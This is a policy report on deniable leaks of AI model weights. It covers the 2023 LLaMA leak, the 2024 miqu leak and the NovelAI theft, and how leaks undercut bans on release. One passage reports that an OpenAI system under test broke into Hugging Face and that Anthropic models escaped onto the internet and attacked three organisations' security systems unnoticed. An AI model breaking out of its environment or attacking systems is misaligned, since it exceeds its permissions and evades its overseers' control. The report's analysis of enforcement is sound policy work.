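# Deniable leaks of AI model weights and the enforcement of limits on deliberate release

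## What a deniable leak is and why it matters to a ban on releasing weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

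Some lawyers and officials want limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models, since criminals can download a public model as easily as anyone else. Such a limit usually punishes a firm for choosing to publish. But weights can also leak, meaning that they reach the public without any decision that the developer acknowledges, whatever the cause. A deniable leak is one that the holder arranged or knowingly allowed while staying able to deny it. The holder can be any firm, person or state body with a copy, including customers, researchers and cloud companies as well as the developer. If the denial stands, the holder has made the model public, and the enforcer (the regulator, prosecutor, court or treaty body that applies the limit) has nobody to punish.

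The two best-known leaks of model weights are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed miqu in 2024. Nobody has shown that either company intended its weights to get out. The possibility of a deniable leak is a weakness in the design of a ban on releasing weights, but nobody has yet documented a company leaking weights this way.

### Why one public copy is enough

Model weights are easy to copy exactly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users can often remove the guardrails meant to stop the model from helping with hacking or bioweapons. Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they are not copied with the file. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that after a few rounds of modification and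 resharing, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files went. An enforcer who arrives the next day can do little more than get a link taken down. A limit on release therefore has to work beforehand, either by physically securing the weights or by making the holder expect punishment, and deniability weakens that expectation.

Having the weights is not always enough to make full use of the largest models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware. A senior engineer at Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the machines and the United States already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes its own weights, so the engineer is not a neutral source, and people without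 the machines can lease computing power from cloud providers. The hardware barrier doesn't undo a leak, but it reduces the number of people who can use a leaked model well, and it may give governments a second place to act. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

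The posted file is little help in working out whether a leak was deliberate. Weights are long arrays of numbers, and the numbers are the same whether a chief executive approved the upload or a thief made it. An investigator can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and confirm that the posted copy matches the developer's own. This shows that the weights are genuine, but not who wanted them public. A developer can also plant a fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs in each copy it hands out, and use it to identify whose copy leaked. The fingerprint still doesn't show whether anyone intended the leak, because a customer's copy can get out with the customer's approval, without it, or with the developer's approval.

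How a weights file is published is better evidence of whether the release was deliberate than the file itself. An official release normally comes with a licence, documentation and a named account. When Moonshot uploaded the Kimi K3 weights on July 27, a day ahead of its announced schedule, nobody needed to investigate who had done it. But a holder of weights that wants to fake a theft can publish the file without any of these.

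### Six routes to publication

The table separates the ways weights can become public, but a real case can fit more than one row. For example, a thief may well take weights from a careless firm.

| Route | Who decided | Who benefits | What an enforcer would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged release | The developer, openly | The developer and its users | That the rule covered this model |
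| Staged leak | The holder, in secret | The holder, less whatever income needs an official licence | Who posted the copy, and that the holder told them to or agreed |
| Leak knowingly tolerated | Someone else acts; the holder lets it happen | The person who leaks, and the holder | That the holder knew and could have stopped it |
| Careless loss | Nobody at the holder | Whoever finds the copy; the holder only by luck | Negligence, a failure to take the care that the law expects |
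| Insider theft | An employee or contractor, against the holder's wishes | The insider, or a buyer | Who the insider was, and that nobody above had given permission |
| Outside theft | A criminal, a rival or a foreign state | The thief, and perhaps the thief's sponsor | That a break-in happened, and who was behind it |

Only the second and third rows are deniable leaks. A rule against deliberate publication easily covers the first row and, in principle, the staged leak. Whether it covers a tolerated leak depends on its wording, because letting something happen is not obviously the same as publishing. In the last three rows the holder has not broken such a rule, so a holder with something to hide would want its case to look like one of them.

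Benefiting from a leak is weak evidence that a holder staged it, but it gives some indication of who would have a motive. Chinese start-ups publish weights partly for the attention, which helps them find investors and staff, and partly because they lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Webster reports that Moonshot, and later Alibaba, have also sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that run their models for paying customers. A leak forfeits most of that revenue, since a stolen model comes with no licence and a reputable host is unlikely to offer it or pay for it. But a leak still puts the model in use around the world and leaves rivals that charge for access facing a free competitor. Chipmakers willing to use a stolen file can also tune their hardware to it. A staged leak therefore suits a holder that cares more about spread than about sales, such as a state body that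 wants the technology in use abroad. The leading American laboratories would be poorly served by one because they depend on selling access to their models.

The hardest distinction to make is between a tolerated leak and a careless loss, because the two can look identical from outside. In both cases, a customer's copy might sit on a poorly guarded server, someone warns the developer, nobody acts, and the weights appear online. The cases differ in what particular people at the company knew and whether they ignored the warning on purpose. A staged leak involves an instruction, which somebody may have written down or may later describe to a prosecutor, but a company can tolerate a leak without anyone giving one.

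A company's claim that it did not know about a leak can also be quite believable. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had got onto the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Just Security notes that neither company noticed while it was happening; discovery took days or weeks. These were break-ins by models, not leaks of weights. Still, if leading laboratories can miss events of that size on systems they run, a claim of ignorance will often be true, and an enforcer will find it hard to treat a false one as suspicious.

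Insider theft raises a different difficulty because people within a company can disagree about whether to release weights. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management put more emphasis on income from paid access. Alibaba settled the dispute through ordinary corporate decisions. If an engineer on the losing side had posted the files instead, that would have been insider theft. If a senior manager had first hinted to the engineer that nobody would mind, it would have been a staged leak, or at least a tolerated one, but the upload would have looked exactly the same.

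### The gap in one example

Suppose a rule fines a firm $300 million for publishing the weights of a restricted model, and the firm would gain $100 million from having the model public. Publishing openly would lose the firm $200 million, so the rule deters it. But the firm could instead secretly put a copy on a file-sharing network, report a theft to the police and send takedown requests. A leak brings no licence income, so suppose it is worth only $60 million to the firm. If the enforcer has a one in ten chance of proving that the firm was behind the leak, the expected fine is $30 million, and the firm gains $30 million on average.

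The figures are invented, but the rule behind them is general. A fine deters a staged leak only if the fine multiplied by the chance of proof exceeds what the leak is worth to the firm, which here requires a chance of proof above one in five. The enforcer could instead double the fine, and the firm would then break even at a one-in-ten chance of proof. But courts tend to ask for stronger evidence as penalties grow, so a larger fine may also lower the chance of proof and offset part of the gain.

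The example leaves out what a deniable leak would cost the firm. A firm that announces a theft tells its customers and investors that it cannot keep secrets. It must also trust everyone who took part to stay quiet for years. For many firms those costs would exceed $30 million, and at present they probably protect against such leaks better than any statute. They matter less to a small laboratory with few customers, or to one whose government approves of the leak.

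### Where open release stands in December 2026

Hardly anyone needs a deniable leak today, because publishing strong models remains lawful in most circumstances and is common. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese; Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

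China has one new restriction in force. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. They also required exporters to register covered exports from that day until the revised list takes effect. Comments on the draft closed on November 15. The registration duty covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, transfers of control to foreign owners and any other case the Ministry of Commerce specifies. It does not explicitly mention free publication to the whole world, and it is unclear whether an open licence counts as a licence for use abroad.

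The draft would place few limits on open release. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. But a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licensing, more or less approval on filing, for open-sourcing AI technology, in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover access through websites and apps. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public while the draft was still pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

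The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means. If a leak counted as a similar means, it would free the weights from control as well as shield the holder from blame. An American rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, raised much the same question because it required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but not published weights. The US government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

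Washington had imposed no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, though bills are pending (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the United States has no legal tool for controlling weights. That seems right for weights already published but too broad for unpublished ones. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality.

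Companies are adding limits of their own. DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3 under which an internal committee must approve the release of any weights that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model in a risk area such as cyberattack. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) reasonably doubts whether such voluntary promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. If such a committee refused a release, the company would also have staff who want the model public but aren't allowed to publish it, and open-weight companies have almost no staff in that position now.

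Deniable leaks would become a practical problem if governments restricted the release of weights further, as some scholars in China want. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, and another by Chen Bing of Nankai University to keep core technology bearing on national security closed in principle. Chinese officials have also raised the idea, at meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, of treating unauthorised disclosure or theft of AI technology as a national security violation, although Quartz (2026) reported that the talks had no timetable and might lead to nothing. Such an offence would give prosecutors a reason to investigate every leak, including those a company reports as theft.

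## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on February 24, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that day that Meta wanted to generate interest in its own technology while Google and Microsoft were getting the attention. LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The largest is roughly a fortieth the size of Kimi K3 but was strong for its time. Meta said that even the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on many tests. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, that version could run on a single data-centre chip that rented for a few dollars an hour.

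Meta licensed the LLaMA weights for non-commercial research and said it would consider applications case by case from academics, industrial laboratories and people in government and civil society. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved an application, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address issued to that recipient, to paste into a short script that downloaded the files. The recipient then had a complete copy, and only the licence and Meta's claim of copyright discouraged passing it on.

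### The leak and the takedown requests

About a week later, someone using the name llamanon posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The post linked to a torrent, a download that users serve to one another, so no single host can remove it. Sources disagree about the date. The Verge gives March 3, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives Friday, the same day. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, or 16:15 UTC on March 2. It was then Thursday morning in most of the United States, so time zones can't explain the later date. March 2 is the better date for the post. Most people outside 4chan probably heard of it on March 3.

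On March 3 a GitHub user submitted a pull request (a proposed edit) to add the torrent to Meta's LLaMA instructions. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The user included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the application process. A second pull request offered another set of the weights.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, then noticed that the torrent also contained the download script, which still had a working link to Meta's servers. He published a tool that used the link. "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually," he told The Verge in an interview that he later posted as shawwn. For a few hours, anyone could download all four models, 235 gigabytes, from Meta in about 19 minutes. According to Presser's notes in *llama-dl*, signed shawwn, the link stopped working at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, on what must have been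 March 5, more than two and a half days after the 4chan post. Within another hour and a quarter, he had copied everything to a different company's servers, from which the download took 98 minutes.

Meta began sending takedown requests to Hugging Face around March 6. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had called one LLaMA page an unauthorised distribution of its property, and invited Meta and the page's owner to respond in public. On March 20 a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against Presser's tool under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of material from websites. GitHub took down the tool and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all.

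GitHub reversed the takedown after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which cites Business Insider. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner starts a legal action first, so Meta evidently chose not to start one. It may have feared a ruling that nobody owns a copyright in model weights, though that is a guess.

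By then users had adapted the models to run on much cheaper hardware. The DeepLearning.AI article *Runaway LLaMA* mentions a programmer who ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a converted copy of the smallest model posted by Neko-Institute-of-Science, was still on Hugging Face in late 2024, with a torrent link for the larger sizes. Meta's copyright claims mostly restrained people who wanted to stay on good terms with the company. Stanford researchers, for example, built a model called Alpaca on top of LLaMA but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

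### What is known about the leaker

Nobody has publicly identified llamanon, but Meta had a good lead. Presser, writing as shawwn, concluded that the link in the torrent was the one Meta had emailed to the leaker. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. If they are right, Meta could presumably have traced the link to a specific application.

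The magazine adds that Meta designed the identifier to catch leakers. That may overstate its purpose, since signed links are also an ordinary way to keep strangers off a server. The weights themselves probably carried no fingerprint. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched.

Even a name on the form might not have identified who posted the files. An applicant could have used a colleague's university address, shared the download with a whole laboratory, or had the link stolen. Meta does not appear to have named a suspect, and no lawsuit or prosecution against the leaker has come to light. Its known legal steps were against people who passed copies on. Presser had predicted some of this restraint, because he thought Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it went after people for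 using something it advertised as open source.

In its statement to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta neither confirmed nor denied a leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. When The Verge asked whether the files were genuine and where they had come from, Meta refused to answer. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta said it would continue its open research.

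The remark about circumvention puts the blame on outsiders, but it could describe an applicant who lied on the form, an approved researcher who posted the files, or everyone who downloaded them from 4chan. The word "tried" also leaves open whether anyone succeeded. An enforcer could do almost nothing with the remark, because it does not commit Meta to any account that later evidence could contradict. The GitHub notice is only slightly more useful. In it, the contractor stated a good-faith belief that Meta had not authorised the use of its material. The contractor's declaration under penalty of perjury, however, concerned its authority to act for the copyright owner, and the notice does not explain how the weights got out.

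### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2023). Their letter was an early official attempt to judge a leak of weights, and it did not settle who had leaked them. The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and called the model's appearance on BitTorrent regrettable but predictable. With so few protections in place, they wrote, "Meta should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", which accuses the company of carelessness. They also wrote that Meta "must have anticipated" the potential for abuse. This comes closer to accusing Meta of knowledge, and they offered little evidence for it. The press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), went a little further,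 stating that Meta had "only purported" to limit the release to approved researchers.

The senators came close to alleging a motive in one sentence, which contrasted Meta's description of the event as a leak with a statement by its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, that open models were key to the company's commercial success. Little evidence supports this suggestion. The senators gave no source for either half of the sentence, and the Meta statements that Vice, The Verge and CyberScoop quoted do not contain the word "leak". LeCun's view of open models was also common among researchers, and it has no bearing on how the files reached 4chan.

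The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used against public dissemination, and whether it had assessed the risk of the weights reaching people it had not approved. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead. They requested records of any effort to track the leaked copies and set a deadline of June 15. Full answers would have done much to show whether Meta had been careless. But the senators did not ask whether Meta knew whose link was in the torrent, or whether anyone at the company had approved the leak or been told to expect it, which an investigator who suspected a staged leak would have asked first.

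Supporters of open models saw the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told VentureBeat that it carried an unspoken "or else", and that such pressure could end up regulating open source without any formal regulation. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk, because it was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than existing open ones. He and Falcon also noted that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since published a better model. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was openly reproducing LLaMA's training data, dismissed the worry about spam, saying that spammers had cheaper tools.

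Some of these critics had a commercial interest in open models, though Manning's argument holds up well regardless. They were defending the publication of models as strong as LLaMA. The senators also complained, more narrowly, that a company that says it is restricting access should take care to do so, and the critics mostly did not address this.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told employees that week that Meta remained committed to open science. Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the senators.

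The leak came up again in a copyright suit on July 7, 2023. In *Complaint*, Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) accused Meta of training LLaMA on their books without permission. They noted that Meta had not disclosed its criteria for access, who had received the models, or "what role it had, if any, in the leak". The leak was only background, since none of their six claims concerned it, and even the negligence claim was about the handling of their books. Sookman (2025) reports that Meta won partial summary judgment in June 2025 because the court found that its use of the books was fair use. In July 2026 the judge made the plaintiffs wait to appeal, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). The court did not need to identify llamanon to make these rulings, and no sworn account of the leak by anyone at Meta seems to have become public.

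### How the record fits the six routes

Meta acknowledged giving the weights to approved researchers but never to the public. The event therefore falls outside the first route, acknowledged release, even though the senators sometimes called it a release.

An approved applicant, or someone close to one, most likely posted the files. Approved applicants also held the weights, so if llamanon was one of them, this was a staged leak in which the applicant secretly decided to release the weights and posted them under a pseudonym. This could have happened without any decision by Meta. A rule that bound only developers would not apply to such an applicant.

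There is no direct evidence, such as an instruction, a witness or a message, that Meta staged the leak. The link in the torrent counts slightly against that possibility. Meta's own staff could presumably have obtained the weights without filling in the form, so an applicant's link suggests that an applicant leaked them. Meta might have planted the link to create that impression, but it would then probably have used the link to identify the apparent culprit, and it never did so publicly.

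On whether Meta tolerated the leak, nobody has produced a specific warning to the company from before March 2. Meta was slow to act afterwards, leaving the link open for days and taking 18 days to send the GitHub notice. This delay is weaker evidence of tolerance than it might seem. Meta closed the link in the middle of a weekend night, within hours of Presser publicising it, which suggests it acted once it noticed.

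The evidence best supports describing Meta's own part as careless loss, because its access scheme made a leak likely even if Meta did not plan one. As a hypothetical illustration, if each approved recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, with 1,000 recipients and about 95% with 3,000. Meta has not disclosed the actual number of recipients.

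One case also weakly suggests that Meta's approval process was not very strict. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a chatbot that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built on the 13-billion-parameter model. Users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. One case does not establish negligence, which would depend on how Meta actually vetted applicants and on what care was reasonable for a model this capable in early 2023.

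The same arithmetic is relevant to whether Meta tolerated the leak. If its managers had calculated that a leak was almost certain and had gone ahead anyway, it would be fair to say that they knowingly allowed it. The senators asked about risk assessments to find out whether Meta had foreseen the leak in this way.

Theft is harder to assess. No source reports that a Meta employee took the weights or that anyone broke into Meta's systems, and the applicant's link makes both less likely. A thief could still have taken the files or the link from a university or laboratory that had them legitimately.

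### Llama 2 and the question of motive

Meta released its next model, Llama 2, on July 18, 2023, four and a half months after the leak and six weeks after the senators' letter. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) no longer limited the weights to researchers and permitted many commercial uses. VentureBeat had reported in June that Meta was planning a commercial version. A company that gives away its next model sees some benefit in wide use of its weights, and that is a motive for letting the first one leak.

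An earlier sign of the same attitude appears in Meta's original LLaMA paper, which describes the training data as "compatible with open sourcing", a phrase quoted by Kadrey and his fellow plaintiffs. Because the paper came out before the leak, it is better evidence of what Meta wanted in February than anything the company did in July. It suggests Meta was at least keeping open the possibility of a public release by ordinary means.

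The leak may have helped bring about Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly. In the weeks after March 2, outside developers got LLaMA running on cheap machines and built new models on it at no cost to Meta. Seeing this may have persuaded managers who had been undecided about open release. If so, the release of Llama 2 is not evidence of a plan made before the leak.

Meta also had little need to stage a leak, since no ban prevented it from publishing weights, and it later released Llama 2 openly. The strongest reason for suspicion is that a leak would have spared Meta criticism. In late 2022 Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, three days after launch because the model produced fake and racist material, so the company had reason to be nervous about another public release. But a leak was a poor substitute for a public release, because the non-commercial licence still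 kept law-abiding businesses from building products on the model.

A company that likes open models is more likely to stage a leak, but it is also more likely to approve applicants freely and give them complete copies, which could lead to a leak it didn't intend. Meta's release of Llama 2 makes both explanations more believable, so it does little to show which is true.

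## The 2024 miqu leak and other releases of uncertain authority

A model from Mistral, a Paris start-up founded by former Google and Meta employees, leaked almost eleven months after Meta's LLaMA did. Meta never publicly said who was responsible for the LLaMA leak. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave an explanation for his company's leak within about three days, but outsiders have had no way to check it.

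### The upload and Mensch's explanation

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files that day. In *miqu 70b*, a description a few lines long, the uploader called the model the "first model in the potential series" but gave no licence and did not say who had trained it. The uploader did know how to run the model, recommending Mistral's prompt format and warning users in capital letters not to change a setting that governs how it handles long texts. Someone at Mistral or one of its customers would have known these things, though a skilled outsider might have worked them out from the files.

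The model soon attracted attention for its performance, which on one benchmark came close to that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some users suspected that Mistral was covertly leaking its own model, while others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

Dataconomy (2024) dates Mensch's reply on X to January 31. He blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He wrote that Mistral had retrained the old model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and that its main training had finished the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. He added that the company had made good progress since then and told readers to stay tuned.

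He named neither the customer nor the employee, and neither appears to have come forward. If his account is right, this was insider theft from the customer by its employee. If a manager at the customer had approved the upload, it would instead have been a staged leak by the customer. In either case, Mistral had given a complete copy to a company whose staff it did not control, much as Meta had done with its approved applicants.

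Mensch's account is probably true. Mistral could lawfully have published the model itself and had already published others, so it had little need to disguise a release as a leak. The leak also gave away something close to what the company was selling. Mistral Medium, its best model at the time, was available only through a paid service with a waiting list, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu outperformed Mistral Medium in some tests. Mensch also had to admit that early customers had received a reworked Meta model, which was slightly awkward for a rival of Meta.

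On the other hand, the leak was good publicity for Mistral. VentureBeat took Mensch's "stay tuned" as a hint that the company might soon match or exceed GPT-4, and devoted much of its article to what that would mean for OpenAI. An unnamed customer is also a convenient culprit, since nobody can ask it for its version. An investigator with legal powers could have tested the story fairly easily by asking Mistral for the customer's name, then asking the customer for its download records and its correspondence with Mistral. No public authority seems to have tried, and they may not have had a reason to, because no rule prohibited the release.

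### Quantisation and the watermark

Mensch described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantisation stores weights at lower precision so that a model takes up less memory. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes. A quantised file divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. It then stores each weight as a small whole number that marks the nearest step on that scale. Four bits per weight allow 16 steps. If the steps run from −0.8 to 0.7 in increments of 0.1, weights of 0.187 and 0.234 both become 0.2, and their original values can't be recovered from the file.

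Miqudev's repository *miqu-1-70b* held three quantised versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, which works out to roughly 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits for each of the model's 70 billion weights. The largest file was about a third of the size of a 16-bit copy, small enough for a well-equipped desktop computer.

The missing precision did not hold users back much. Someone using the name 152334H soon converted miqu back into a 16-bit format. This could not restore the digits lost to rounding, but it produced files that standard training tools accept, and Labonne called the result a good version. *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* describes a larger model that another user, wolfram, built from it by stacking three overlapping runs of its 80 layers to make 120. A rule that covered only full-precision weights would therefore miss much that people can use and build on. Each conversion also changes the file's hash while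 leaving the model's behavior almost the same, so an enforcer could not rely on hashes to find copies.

The watermark is harder to assess because Mensch did not explain it. Every copy may have carried the same hidden mark, which would show only that the model was Mistral's. Or each copy may have carried a different mark, called a fingerprint, which would have let Mistral identify whose copy had leaked. Mensch's quick answer is consistent with a fingerprint but does not prove there was one. If Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, it could have asked each of them, or the customer responsible might have come forward.

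In the discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had evaded the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantised version, and that the leaker might have made only the smaller files. The second user gave no source, but the claim is consistent with Mensch's wording. If it is correct, Mistral may have been able to match the largest file directly against the copies it had sent out.

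Even with a fingerprint, Mistral would have needed the customer's records or a confession to learn that an employee had leaked the model out of enthusiasm. Mensch did not say which he had. He also said Mistral had "distributed quite openly" the old model, which is hard to reconcile with giving it to only a few selected customers. The more people who had the files, the harder it would be to identify the uploader from a customer's name.

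### A request for credit

Mensch also replied on the model's page. His Hugging Face profile, *Arthur Mensch*, lists a pull request to the miqu repository titled *Might consider attribution*, which had no further description. One user called it the funniest pull request of all time. Another asked Mensch to release the whole model now that it was out. A third was furious with the others, called the model stolen, and said a games company in Mistral's position would have sent takedown notices and possibly sued.

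Mistral does not appear to have demanded a takedown. A Hugging Face user filed a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that the site should remove the model unless the uploader explained where it came from. Other users replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. One asked Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before removing anything, saying the company did not seem to care. The repository was still online about a year later, and wolfram's enlarged version was still there in August 2026.

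A takedown would have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Mistral gave up that protection, perhaps because it thought an old model was not worth the trouble, or because it remembered that Meta's notices had failed to contain LLaMA. Goodwill may have mattered too. wolfram credited Mistral as the original developer and told readers to use its newer official models, while arguing that nobody can own a copyright in weights produced by a machine.

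Mensch's joke is evidence of how he felt once the model was out, but only weak evidence of whether he had wanted it out beforehand. The joke carried no legal risk at the time. Under a ban on release, it could help a prosecutor argue that Mistral had approved of the leak, and any competent lawyer would tell a chief executive to send the takedown notice and keep quiet. Companies' relaxed behaviour in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how a company with something to hide would behave under a ban.

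### Official releases that looked like leaks

People suspected Mistral of staging the leak partly because of how it normally released models. In September 2023 it announced Mistral 7B by posting a torrent link on X without explanation. 404 Media found that the model would readily give instructions for killing one's wife, and interpreted the bare link as an ideological statement. Mistral released its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same way on December 8. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company was well known for releasing models "without any paper, blog, code or press release". Jay Scambler, who advocates open-source AI, thought Mistral did this to create buzz.

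According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Mixtral of experts*, the licence and explanation for Mixtral came three days after the torrent. Mensch's explanation of miqu also came about three days after the upload. In both cases, people who found the files on the first day had a strong model with no documentation or stated licence. The main difference was that Mistral's own account posted the Mixtral link, while a pseudonymous account posted miqu.

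Mistral continued to release models by posting bare links after the leak. On April 10, 2024, it posted one to the 281-gigabyte Mixtral 8x22B, a practice that Willison (2024), in *10th April 2024*, called its "now standard operating procedure". In a forum discussion started by The Hobbyist, one reader noticed that the model had no licence, blog post or announcement and mistakenly thought it had been leaked. Another reader explained that Mistral had released earlier models the same way. Only a few months before, others had suspected that the earlier leak was an official release in disguise.

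A missing licence is stronger evidence of an unauthorised release if the company normally publishes licences on release day than if it often adds them later. An enforcer would do better to check who controlled the account that posted the files. For Mixtral, this check would have shown within minutes that the release was authorised. It doesn't help when the account is pseudonymous, because a company's own staff can open such an account as easily as a customer's staff can.

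A regulator could remove some of this confusion with little effort by requiring developers to announce every release from a registered account, with a signed statement of what the files are. Any other appearance of the weights would immediately count as a leak, and the developer would have to say so. This would not reveal who was behind a leak, but it would stop a company from waiting for the public's reaction before deciding whether to claim the release.

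### Two image models in 2022

Anlatan suffered a much clearer theft in October 2022. Its subscription service, NovelAI, sold access to its own version of Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text. According to Analytics India Magazine, a 4chan user extracted that version through an exploit on GitHub, and it spread across the internet, letting anyone make the images NovelAI had reserved for paying users. Anlatan had an obvious reason to keep the model private, and no evidence has emerged that it wanted the model released.

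While looking for the culprits, Anlatan found some of its code in a popular program for running Stable Diffusion and accused the program's developer, known as automatic1111, of theft. The magazine calls the allegation unfounded and reports that automatic1111's code was open source and older than NovelAI's. By then Stability AI, which had launched Stable Diffusion and was a partner of NovelAI, had distanced itself from automatic1111. Even a genuine victim can accuse the wrong person, so an enforcer should not treat a company's public accusation as proof of who was responsible.

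On November 30 Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a takedown notice against a user whose page linked to the leaked files and against 23 copies of that page. Anlatan stated, under penalty of perjury, that the user had no authorisation to access the original code or to distribute it. It also said this was the second time it had caught the same user sharing its "model and development code". This is a firmer denial than Mensch's post on X, because a false one could have legal consequences. But it concerned someone who was passing the files on, and a company that had secretly arranged a leak could truthfully make the same complaint about a stranger who later shared the files.

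Stable Diffusion reportedly appeared on 4chan in August 2022, before its official release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* describes users making pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, though the entry is based on a single report. Stability AI was about to publish the model, so the early copy mainly made it available sooner.

Timing would matter more under a law that required safety tests or a permit before publication. A developer waiting for approval could gain from an early leak even if it expected to get the permit, because the model would reach users before the tests were finished. The developer could then argue that refusing the permit was pointless. It could also easily blame somebody else for the leak, since many testers and business partners may already have the files in the weeks before a launch.

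### Security failures at Anthropic in 2026

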